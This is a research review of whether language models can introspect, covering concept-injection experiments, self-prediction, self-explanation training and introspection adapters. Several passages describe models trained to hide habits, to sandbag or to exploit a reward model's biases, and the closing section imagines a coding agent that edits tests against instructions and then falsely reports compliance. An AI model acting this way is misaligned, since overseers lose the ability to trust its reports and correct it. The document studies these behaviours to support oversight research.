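An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The model would then appear to detect injections without monitoring anything. In a hypothetical example, an injection adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes", ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". This raises the probability from 0.25 to only 1.8 percent on a question where the log-odds start at −6, but from 12 to 50 percent where they start at −2.

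Lindsey checked for a general push toward "yes" by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise. This is good evidence against a strong general push, but a push can change an uncertain answer while leaving a confident one almost unchanged. The control therefore needs unrelated questions on which the model is about as sure of its "no" as it is on the question about its internal state.

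*Introspection or entropy?* examines whether a similar effect explains results in open models. An injection that only raised the entropy of the model's answers, making them less certain, would also make "yes" more likely when the model would otherwise firmly answer "no".

In a 2025 study of partial introspection, Hahami and colleagues found that a model's yes-or-no reports of injections came partly from a general bias towards answering "yes". But the model also passed a harder test, identifying which of ten sentences had received the injection, where a general bias towards "yes" would not help. It was better at judging how strong an injection was than at naming the injected concept.

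A model may also be more sensitive to injections than its answers suggest. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that an open model almost always answered "no" when simply asked about injections, although each injection slightly raised the probability of "yes". After they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections the model reported rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

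The document alone did not make the model say "yes". But the injection may still have given the model a general push toward "yes", which changed its answer only because the document had already brought it closer to saying "yes".

The names the model gave are better evidence that it was not responding to noise. Perfect naming would provide log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, of information about which of the nine concepts the researchers had injected. The model's answers provided 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Still, a model could name the concept without monitoring itself, since adding a vector for bread makes it more likely to write "bread".

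### Sensing an anomaly and guessing its content

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* accepts that models can detect injections but argues that they cannot reliably identify the injected concept. On this account, a model detects that something is unusual and then guesses the concept, often choosing a common word.

Some of Lindsey's observations fit this account. One version of Opus 4, trained to avoid refusals, sometimes reported injections in control trials, and its most common guesses were "apple" and "elephant". When Opus 4.1 noticed a random vector, the words it named followed no clear pattern. But guessing common words would not explain how it correctly named "constellations" or "secrecy".

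In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google's open model Gemma 3 27B could detect and name 500 injected concepts, measuring the two abilities separately. At one injection strength, the model detected 10.8 percent of injections and both detected and correctly named 4.6 percent, so it gave the right name in about four of every ten detections. This is far better than random guessing among hundreds of words, but a model that could read the injected concept clearly should do much better.

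### Predicting labels from one's own activations

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions that a test must meet to establish introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, meaning the model must be unable to solve the task from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, meaning the model's report must come from a representation about another representation.

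Second-order computation has been compared to reflection in programming languages such as Smith's 3-LISP. Every language model uses its activations, as every program uses the values in its memory, but that does not mean it represents them as its own states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became too large could detect many injections without any such representation.

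Singh and colleagues applied the privileged-access condition to in-context neurofeedback, a method that Ji-An and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers record a model's activations on a set of sentences and measure how far the activations point in a chosen direction. They give each sentence one of two labels based on this measurement. The model then sees labeled examples and has to predict the label of a new sentence. Ji-An and colleagues took success as a sign that models can monitor their activations.

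But a sentence's meaning also influences its activations. In one version, the chosen direction separated descriptions of right and wrong actions, so a model could predict the labels by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong labels before finding the direction, so that it had no obvious meaning. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

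Another version used the direction along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors for the words in each sentence, taken before any layer had processed them. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

They found the same problem in a test of conflicting beliefs. A model might have learned that the capital of France is Paris but be given a text that says it is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had measured how strongly each answer appeared in the model's activations, sorted the strengths into three classes and asked the model to predict the class. Llama 3 70B predicted the class of the correct answer accurately 46 percent of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did so 48 percent of the time. Classifiers given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50 and 57 percent.

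These classifiers show that the labels can be predicted without access to the model's later activations, which undermines success on these tasks as evidence of privileged access. They do not show that classifiers learn better than the models, because they learned from about 450 examples while the models had 30 in their prompts. Nor do they prove that the models used only the input. The shuffled labels are not conclusive either, because a model could have access to meaningful features of its activations but not to an arbitrary direction.

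In a related test, models must control their activations as well as predict them. Ji-An and colleagues reported some success, but Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by controlling what it writes. Aoki and colleagues prevented this by having models repeat a fixed sentence, and the models showed little control over their activations.

### Distinguishing an injection from a strange prompt

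Concept injection meets the privileged-access condition because the text is identical with and without the injection, but Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true in the same trials, so accuracy alone cannot show which of the two a model detects.

They therefore added trials with a strange prompt and no injection. In the prompt, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, could not stop thinking about it and had to mention it in every response. When the model could answer only "injection" or "no injection", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5 percent of these trials but in only 10.9 percent of trials with a real injection.

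Singh and colleagues then let the models choose between three answers. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B responded to one wording of the question.

| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used the obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model named the prompt as the cause almost as often as it named the injection. With different wording, it did about as well as chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that its reports could reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

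The table shows that the model had some ability to tell the cases apart, since it answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after an obsessive prompt. Detection varied greatly between concepts, though, so this difference may not hold for all of them.

In the main comparison, Singh and colleagues also injected the concepts into Llama 3.1 70B at layer 2, near the start, because detection was most accurate there. Nearly all of the model's layers then process the injected vector, as they would changed words. That may make an injection harder to distinguish from a change in the words than in Lindsey's main experiment, where injection worked best about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1.

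The test is also stricter than introspection requires, since a person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a real self-monitor might not know the source of a state, and that a model could pass their three-way test without second-order computation. They conclude that the existing evidence is insufficient, not that the models lack introspection.

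### Separate machinery for detecting and naming

Looking inside a model may help to distinguish between mechanisms that could produce the same report. Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, did this with Gemma 3 27B. They first tested whether a concept vector triggers detection merely because it points along one direction that makes the model more likely to answer "yes".

They divided the 500 concepts into those the model detected fairly often and those it rarely detected, and found the direction that best captured the average difference between the groups. If this direction fully explained the difference in detection rates, swapping the concepts' components along it between the groups should also swap those rates. The swap lowered the rate for easily detected concepts from 66.1 to 39.0 percent, still well above the other group's 8.8 percent. Swapping everything except that component lowered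 the rate to 44.4 percent.

Another test used pairs of opposite vectors, made by subtracting one concept's vector from another's and then reversing the result. If detection came only from a linear push along one direction, reversing a vector that pushes towards "yes" should push towards "no". But in 23.3 percent of pairs of easily detected concepts, both vectors triggered detection. This is strong evidence that a single linear push is not the whole explanation. One direction still accounts for a substantial part of the effect, and the results do not rule out a more complicated bias towards "yes".

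Macar and colleagues then traced detection to a two-stage mechanism. In the layers soon after the injection, features they call evidence carriers respond to disturbances in many directions. Later "gate" features promote the answer "no" by default, but the evidence carriers suppress them, which can allow the model to report the injection. Identifying what was injected relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. This fits the claim that a model can detect a disturbance without identifying its content.

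Before it was trained to act as an assistant, Gemma lacked this circuit and reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to detect injections appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Earlier training that only taught the model to imitate good answers had not produced this ability.

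Training that teaches a model to deny having thoughts may also suppress accurate reports. To test this, Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals.

| Gemma 3 27B | Injection detected | Detected and correctly named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

In a separate test, researchers trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations. For injected concepts not used in training, the vector raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by 55, with no increase in false alarms. The researchers added the same vector whether or not they injected a concept, so it could not itself indicate which trials contained an injection. The model must already have had a mechanism sensitive to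 injections, which the vector made more effective. But the vector was trained for this task, so the result does not show that the model uses the mechanism in ordinary conversations.

### Attention heads that report a position

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, studied a task from September 2026 that does not require another model to judge the answers. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers either inject a concept at one of them or do nothing, and the model must answer with the affected word's label or "none". They score only the first output token, so the model cannot use its own earlier output as a clue.

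| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. Random vectors of the same size led to worse results than guessing, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the models' success. A general push towards "yes" does not explain it either, because the model has to pick the right position. The results are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and some labels worked badly. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues also used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so other concepts would probably give lower scores.

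They traced the answers to particular attention heads, which carry out a layer's attention step in parallel. To test what a head does, they replaced its output in one run with its output from another run on the same text.

In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers (2.8 to 4.2 percent of its heads) influenced whether the model reported any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select which position it reported. When the researchers redirected a router head's attention to another position, the model most often reported that position instead, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

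When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at another, the model usually reported the second position. But if the gate heads had their normal outputs, the model tended to answer "none" even when the router heads carried the location. A model can therefore have information about where a disturbance is and fail to report it.

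Zou and colleagues' circuit differs in its details from Macar and colleagues', partly because the two teams used different tasks and methods. Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of parts of a model, while Zou and colleagues studied the model's own attention heads. Both teams found a gate that controls whether the model reports anything and separate components that help determine what it reports.

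Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection. They say a model has introspective access if it detects a change in its activations and its report depends on that change through an internal route, provided the report is more than a direct translation of the change. Their results are strong evidence for introspection in the sense used here, but weaker evidence for the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require. A circuit can detect a disturbance and pass its position to the output without representing the disturbance as one of the model's own states.

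Singh and colleagues suggest further signs to look for. A feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it, for example to express more doubt. Researchers should also be able to distinguish it from a simple cue, such as the size of the activations. A feature that measures only their size may seem to respond to injections, but it will raise a false alarm when activations are large for another reason.

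### Shiller's reassessment

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of concept-injection research, repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models, and tests how much of the results rival explanations could account for. Shiller also examines whether models deny having mental states because of what they have learned about being an AI. Such denials could hide accurate detection of internal states.

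Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. He thinks this generally weakens the case for introspection but does not settle the question. The models most likely to introspect belong to the leading AI companies, and outsiders cannot inject concepts into them. Shiller therefore argues that researchers with access need to show that their models differ from open ones.

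This judgement depends partly on whether one thinks current training is likely to produce introspection. Shiller assumes that we should not take this for granted. Someone who expects training to produce it, perhaps because it helps a model recognise words wrongly attributed to it, would need less evidence. The circuit studies make it harder to dismiss detection in open models as a simple bias towards "yes", but they do not resolve Shiller's doubt about whether it amounts to real access to the model's states.

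### From injected states to natural ones

Nobody injects concepts into a model in ordinary use, so the results matter mainly for what they suggest about its natural activations. vgel and colleagues argue that if models can detect injected concepts, they can presumably access their natural activations too. This argument has some merit because, as Lindsey points out, models never encounter concept injection in training, so the machinery that detects it must have developed for another purpose.

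However, that purpose could be narrow. A circuit breaker trips when the current surges, but it cannot report the current under normal conditions. Similarly, a model that detects an out-of-place "bread" might be unable to report the ordinary states behind its answers, because nothing about them is out of place.

Natural states are hard to test directly because they follow from the input, so a model may be able to predict something about its activations from the text alone, as the neurofeedback experiments showed. Concept injection avoids this problem by changing the activations without changing the text, but the resulting states may be unlike any that occur naturally.

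The experiment with inserted answers comes closest to bridging this gap. Models usually disowned the inserted word even without an injection, and Lindsey used the injection only to find out what they had relied on to do so. The result suggests that models use their natural activations for at least one purpose, checking whether a word fits what they were about to say.

Another of Lindsey's experiments measured the models' activations without injecting anything. The models copied out a sentence while told to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The activation pattern for the word was stronger when they were told to think about it, but it often stayed above the normal level when they were told not to. However, the word was in the prompt, so attention could have carried its pattern forward, and the models did not have to report anything about their activations.

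Detecting a one-word concept is also much easier than reporting a reason, a preference or a plan. Lindsey leaves open whether models could detect injected reasons, preferences or plans. Training on simple detection may not produce wider self-knowledge. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect injections with 100 percent accuracy and name the concept with 84 percent accuracy. They found only limited transfer from detection to naming, and from either task to controlling its concepts.

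## How well language models explain and predict their own behaviour

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of how well people can explain their own choices. In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it could have influenced them.

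Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about what would plausibly cause it. Much of their evidence came from several experiments in which people who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as people who had been in it. The participants' explanations were sometimes right, but in those cases the people who had only heard the description tended to be right too.

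Both checks also work on language models. Researchers can plant a cause of a model's behaviour and check whether the model's explanation includes it, or test whether a different model explains the behaviour just as well.

### How a model adds two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers found a close parallel to the stockings study when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the sum as somewhere near 92, while another works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Later layers combine the results into 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

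The model's description of how it adds is a confabulation. The model probably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. It separately learned to add by having to predict the right sums.

The schoolbook account still predicts the model's answers well, since both methods give the right sum. But the two methods would produce different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, whereas a model that misjudges the size of the sum but gets the last digit right could get 85 or 105.

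An explanation can therefore correctly predict how a model's answer depends on the input without being faithful to the computation that produced the answer. Most studies test only whether explanations predict behaviour, which is much easier to check.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test whether a model explains its answers faithfully by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the answer is B. If the model chooses B only when given the hint, the hint probably caused the choice, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

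Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with biased prompts in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always A, and the models leaned towards A on new questions. Biases like this lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote step-by-step reasoning to support their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations the team read mentioned the bias.

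Models that write out long reasoning before they answer explain their behaviour better than models that don't, but still poorly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

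A model may fail to mention a hint because it has no usable information about the hint's effect, or because it leaves that information out of its reasoning. Asking the model directly helps to distinguish these explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked the open model Qwen3 8B how its answer would change without the hint. The hint changed the answer in roughly half of the cases, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6 percent. It correctly named the answer it would give without the hint in 96.4 percent of cases where the hint had no effect and 10.3 percent of cases where the hint changed the answer.

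This is a small model, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would answer. Still, it suggests that the problem is more than leaving something out of the written reasoning.

### Predicting one's own answers

It may be easier for a model to predict what it would do than to explain why. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested such predictions with hypothetical prompts. Suppose a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The researchers show it this prompt and ask for the second character of the answer it would give, which is "u". The model has to reply without first writing out "Fuji" or any reasoning.

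Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common reply. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on different sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

To test whether predicting its own behaviour requires a model to have privileged access to itself, researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour correctly 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 49.4 percent for GPT-4o itself. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000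 examples.

The self-trained models also had information that their training examples did not contain. Suppose a model asked for an animal would write "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. When predicting the second character of its reply, it should give "a" a 70 percent chance. The training examples included only the most likely reply to each prompt, not its probability. Even so, on one set of prompts Llama's predicted probabilities for itself were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 when a model trained on another model's behaviour made the prediction.

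In another experiment, after GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent.

The ability was narrow. The models could not predict the length of a long response, the name they would give a story's main character or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues also tested predictions of whether a model would give in to a hint or to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", which matters more for safety than the second letter of a word. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 percent accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent, so this accuracy did not require introspection.

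Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their own behaviour by self-simulation, in which a model computes its answer in earlier layers and then extracts the second character in later ones. This would explain why the models fail on long responses, which do not fit into a single pass. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation could give a model privileged access, but say it would not meet their other condition, second-order computation.

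Self-simulation also reveals nothing about why the model would write "Fuji". Claude 3.5 Haiku could use self-simulation to predict that its answer to 36 + 59 would end in 5 and still give a wrong explanation of how it adds.

### Comparing a model with its close relatives

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly only because the two models differ in training data and design. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared models with near copies of themselves. The study tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

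They measured each model's preference between two sentences, one of them ungrammatical, in two ways. The direct preference comes from the probabilities the model gives to the sentences, and the stated preference from its answer when someone asks which sentence is better:

direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

stated = log P("1" | question) − log P("2" | question)

If model A introspects, its stated preferences should correlate more strongly with its own direct preferences than with those of model B, even if B is almost identical to A.

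The researchers found no such advantage. The models usually picked the grammatical sentence by either method, so they understood the question. But the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. One model's stated preferences predicted another's direct preferences better when the two models were more alike, and a model had no further advantage in predicting its own. The result was the same when the models chose between two continuations of a text, including texts made of random words.

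The test is strict, because even a model with perfect self-knowledge would predict another model with nearly the same preferences almost as well as itself. The result does not contradict Binder's, since Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also did badly before such training. But it means that if a model predicts its own behaviour better than an unrelated model does, this is weak evidence of privileged access.

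Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that models do have an advantage without special training. They gave models four tasks:

- predict a particular word of their next answer
- predict how they would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- work out which of several similar questions had produced a text they wrote
- guess a secret word from clues they had written themselves

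On average, models did better with their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). But Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity, so this comparison has the weakness that Song and colleagues identified. The clue task also adds little evidence, because nearly every model scored above 90 percent on it.

The ethical dilemmas are more informative. The researchers measured how far a forecast q was from the model's eventual choice p using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

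KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

GPT-5.2's forecasts of what it would conclude after reasoning were much closer to its actual conclusions than its immediate answers were. Suppose a model's immediate answer gives option A a 40 percent probability, its forecast gives 70 percent, and its conclusion after reasoning gives 80 percent. The divergence from the conclusion is 0.33 for the immediate answer and 0.03 for the forecast.

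Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that models have access to their longer-term behaviour. A simpler explanation is that asking for a forecast makes the model process the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of a smaller model fits this explanation, because that model's attention spread over more of the text when it made a forecast.

In another of their experiments, Qwen3 8B learned to start its answers to certain questions with particular words. It could then say what its first word would be, although it had never trained on questions about itself. But the question about its first word contained the original question, and the researchers allowed only the 50 trained words as answers, so the model could have succeeded by repeating the word it had learned to associate with that text.

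### Describing habits learned in training

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as choosing risky options or writing insecure code, without naming it. When asked, the models could often describe the habit, for example by stating that the code they write is insecure. The prompt contained no examples of their behaviour, so they could not have inferred the habit by reading their own outputs.

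A model trained to write insecure code may not need to examine itself to describe that behaviour. Song and colleagues suggest that ordinary training text already links insecure code with descriptions of people who write it. Training on the code could then also make the model more likely to produce those descriptions.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used habits that a model could not guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

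score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the attributes, and w₁ to w₅ are weights drawn at random between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were trained on 50 choices by each character but were not given these weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and statistically estimated the weights behind them. These estimates correlated closely with the intended weights (0.84 and 0.87). In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they weighed each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, without this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result.

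A second round of training taught the models to report the weights of 50 characters correctly. For the other 50, the correlations between stated and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which means the stated weights accounted for a little over half of the variation in the actual ones, up from about a quarter. The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

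The models made their earlier choices in other conversations, so they could not have been reading them when reporting the weights. But the researchers worked out the weights from the choices alone, so an outsider can learn them without privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues are agnostic about whether the models introspect. Singh and colleagues point out that the reports may come from stored knowledge about the character instead of from monitoring a decision as it happens.

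Accurate weights also don't show that a model multiplies and adds. It might compare each flat with ones it remembers from training and still make choices that the formula fits well. The report would then match the model's choices but misdescribe how it makes them, as with addition.

### Training models to explain their own activations

Some recent training aims at the computation itself. Li and colleagues take a model, use interpretability tools to produce correct answers to questions about its internals, and train a copy of it to give those answers:

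loss = − average of log p(correct explanation | question)

They trained on three kinds of question:

- **Features:** What sort of text activates a particular direction in the residual stream?
- **Patching:** If researchers replace some activations with those from another input, how does the output change?
- **Hints:** If someone removes a hint from the prompt, how does the answer change?

The data on Llama 3.1 8B's features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into many simpler features. Each feature already had a short description, such as "city names". The researchers inserted the feature's vector into the copy's input in place of a word and trained the copy to produce the description.

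Another language model rated how well the copy's descriptions of features it had not trained on agreed with the existing descriptions. The copy scored 76.2 out of 100, while an approach that looked up the most similar training feature scored 58.5. The copy needed only 0.8 percent of the training data to reach 71 percent of its final score.

Li and colleagues then trained other models to explain the same features. Qwen3 8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 74.1. The gap was wider when the models explained complete activations from ordinary text. On the measure used for that task, the copy scored 49.7, Llama 3.1 70B at most 33.8, and Qwen 21.1. They conclude that models explain themselves better than other models can.

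But the older Llama 3 8B did as well as the copy, with scores of 77.0 and 49.3. Performance seems to depend on having similar activations, not on being the same model. Consistent with this, the larger Llama did much better when the researchers first trained a conversion between its activations and the smaller model's. A closely related model can therefore serve as an interpreter, which is useful in practice but means that the task does not require information that only the model itself has.

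The feature task also differs from ordinary introspection in that researchers choose the vector and give it to the model. The model learns to translate that vector but doesn't learn to detect which vectors are active while it works.

The patching questions come closest to testing whether a model can explain its own computation, because answering them requires predicting what would change if someone altered a particular internal state. A trained copy of Qwen3 8B predicted the result exactly in 64.0 percent of cases, compared with 54.1 percent for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0 percent for Qwen3 8B without that training. These predictions show causal knowledge, but a model could correctly predict the effects of many separate changes without being able to describe the method that connects them.

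### Explanations that follow changed behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, which makes the explanations it learned out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model then describes its old or new behaviour.

In one study, researchers recorded how Qwen3 8B answered questions with and without a cue, and turned the results into explanations of the form "without the cue, the answer would change to B". The cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question, the first- or third-person framing of a moral dispute, or a role for the user, such as fiction writer, that might affect whether the model refused a request. Before training, the model explained only 14 to 18 percent of cases correctly, even with a few examples in the prompt.

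The training minimised two quantities:

loss = explanation error + λ × KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

The second term discourages the model from drifting from its original behaviour, and λ sets how strongly. The model still drifted somewhat. For example, a hint might originally have made it switch from B to A, but after training it might answer B with or without the hint. The explanations it trained on always described the original behaviour.

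On new questions, the trained model's explanations nevertheless matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. When the two behaviours called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its current behaviour in 79 percent of hint questions, 82 percent of moral disputes and 63 percent of requests. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. When they removed the second term, the model's behaviour drifted much further and the coupling disappeared.

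They also checked whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the first model's new behaviour and on correct explanations of it. The copy explained the first model correctly on 78.5 percent of hint questions, while the first model explained itself correctly on about 88 percent, although it had not been trained on those explanations. This is better evidence of privileged access than a comparison between Qwen and Llama, because both models started as the original Qwen.

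| Study | What the model had to state | About itself | Another model about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of its answer | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o about Llama) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether it would give in to a hint or follow-up | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o about Llama) |
| Li and colleagues | What a feature represents (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 77.0 (Llama 3 about Llama 3.1) |
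| Li and colleagues | Effect of replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama about Qwen) |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama about Qwen) |
| Guo and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint, after its behaviour changed | About 88% | 78.5% (a copy of the original Qwen) |

The coupling probably arises because the model learns to reuse the computation that produces its answers. To predict its answer without the hint, it computes that answer, so the explanation changes whenever the answer does. Guo and colleagues tested this by moving activations from one prompt to another at many layers and positions. Changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term.

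The model could also explain behaviour it acquired from other training. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions in an invented vocabulary, without any explanations. It then correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5 percent of these questions. A model that had not learned the answers explained this behaviour only at chance level.

The conditions for coupling are less clear. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately made some of the training explanations wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70 percent of the explanations matched the model's current behaviour, but not when 60 percent or fewer did. Yet coupling also appeared when Qwen was trained only on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's in just 53 percent of cases. Random errors may disrupt coupling more than consistent differences between models do. Guo and colleagues report other evidence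 against their account, which they describe as incomplete.

Each model also learned only one kind of cue, from questions with a fixed form. The explanations cover whether a hint changed the answer and what the answer would have been without it, but not how the hint affected the answer or any influences that nobody asked about.

### Adapters that make models state what they learned

A developer who wants to learn how training changed a model may not know which cue to ask about. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer open questions, such as whether they have any unusual characteristics. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model without changing its original ones.

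The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B and made hundreds of versions of it, each trained into a known habit. One added errors when someone asked it to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter to work with all of these versions:

loss = − average of log p(description of habit i | question, model i + adapter)

The same adapter has to produce a different description for each model, so it must draw on what that model's own training changed rather than memorise one answer. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

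The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden habits, such as flattering users or subtly promoting a country's interests, and not to disclose them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next best method and 44 percent for the best other method that used the model's internals. In direct questioning, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

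Much of the information seems to be in the models already. In a smaller model, adding a single fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. One vector cannot contain descriptions of hundreds of habits, so it must have made the model more likely to express something it already represented.

This does not establish privileged access, because nobody has tested whether a different model could learn to read the same habits from the changed weights or activations. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim their method produces introspection in Binder's sense. An adapter also alters the model it is attached to, so the reports come from a slightly different system than the one people use.

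False reports are a serious problem. When the researchers attached the adapter to the original Llama, it often described habits from its training examples that Llama did not have. They also tested it on two models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of its answers about these models and 15.8 percent of its answers about similar models that did not sandbag. If 5 percent of models sandbag, one such answer raises the probability that a given model does so to only about 10 percent.

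With an adapter, a model's answers can also describe its habits without giving their cause. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on a model that had picked up 52 habits from being trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The model's answers disclosed 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but never the aim behind all of them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

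## Using self-reports for oversight

People who oversee AI agents want self-reports to reveal misconduct they would otherwise miss. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a bug without changing the tests. The agent changes a test anyway, then reports that it followed every instruction.

The agent may lack access to what it did, for example because its software shortened a long log and dropped the record of the edit. It may have the edit in its input but judge it too leniently, as harmless tidying. Or it may have an incentive to mislead, because training rewarded reports of success more than admissions of failure. Such an incentive does not require a human-like wish to deceive.

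The remedy for an inaccurate self-report depends on its cause. A fuller log helps an agent that lacks access to a record of what it did, but not one that has learned to report success regardless of the outcome. A fresh copy of the model may judge an edit less leniently than the copy that made it, but it cannot report an edit that is missing from the log.

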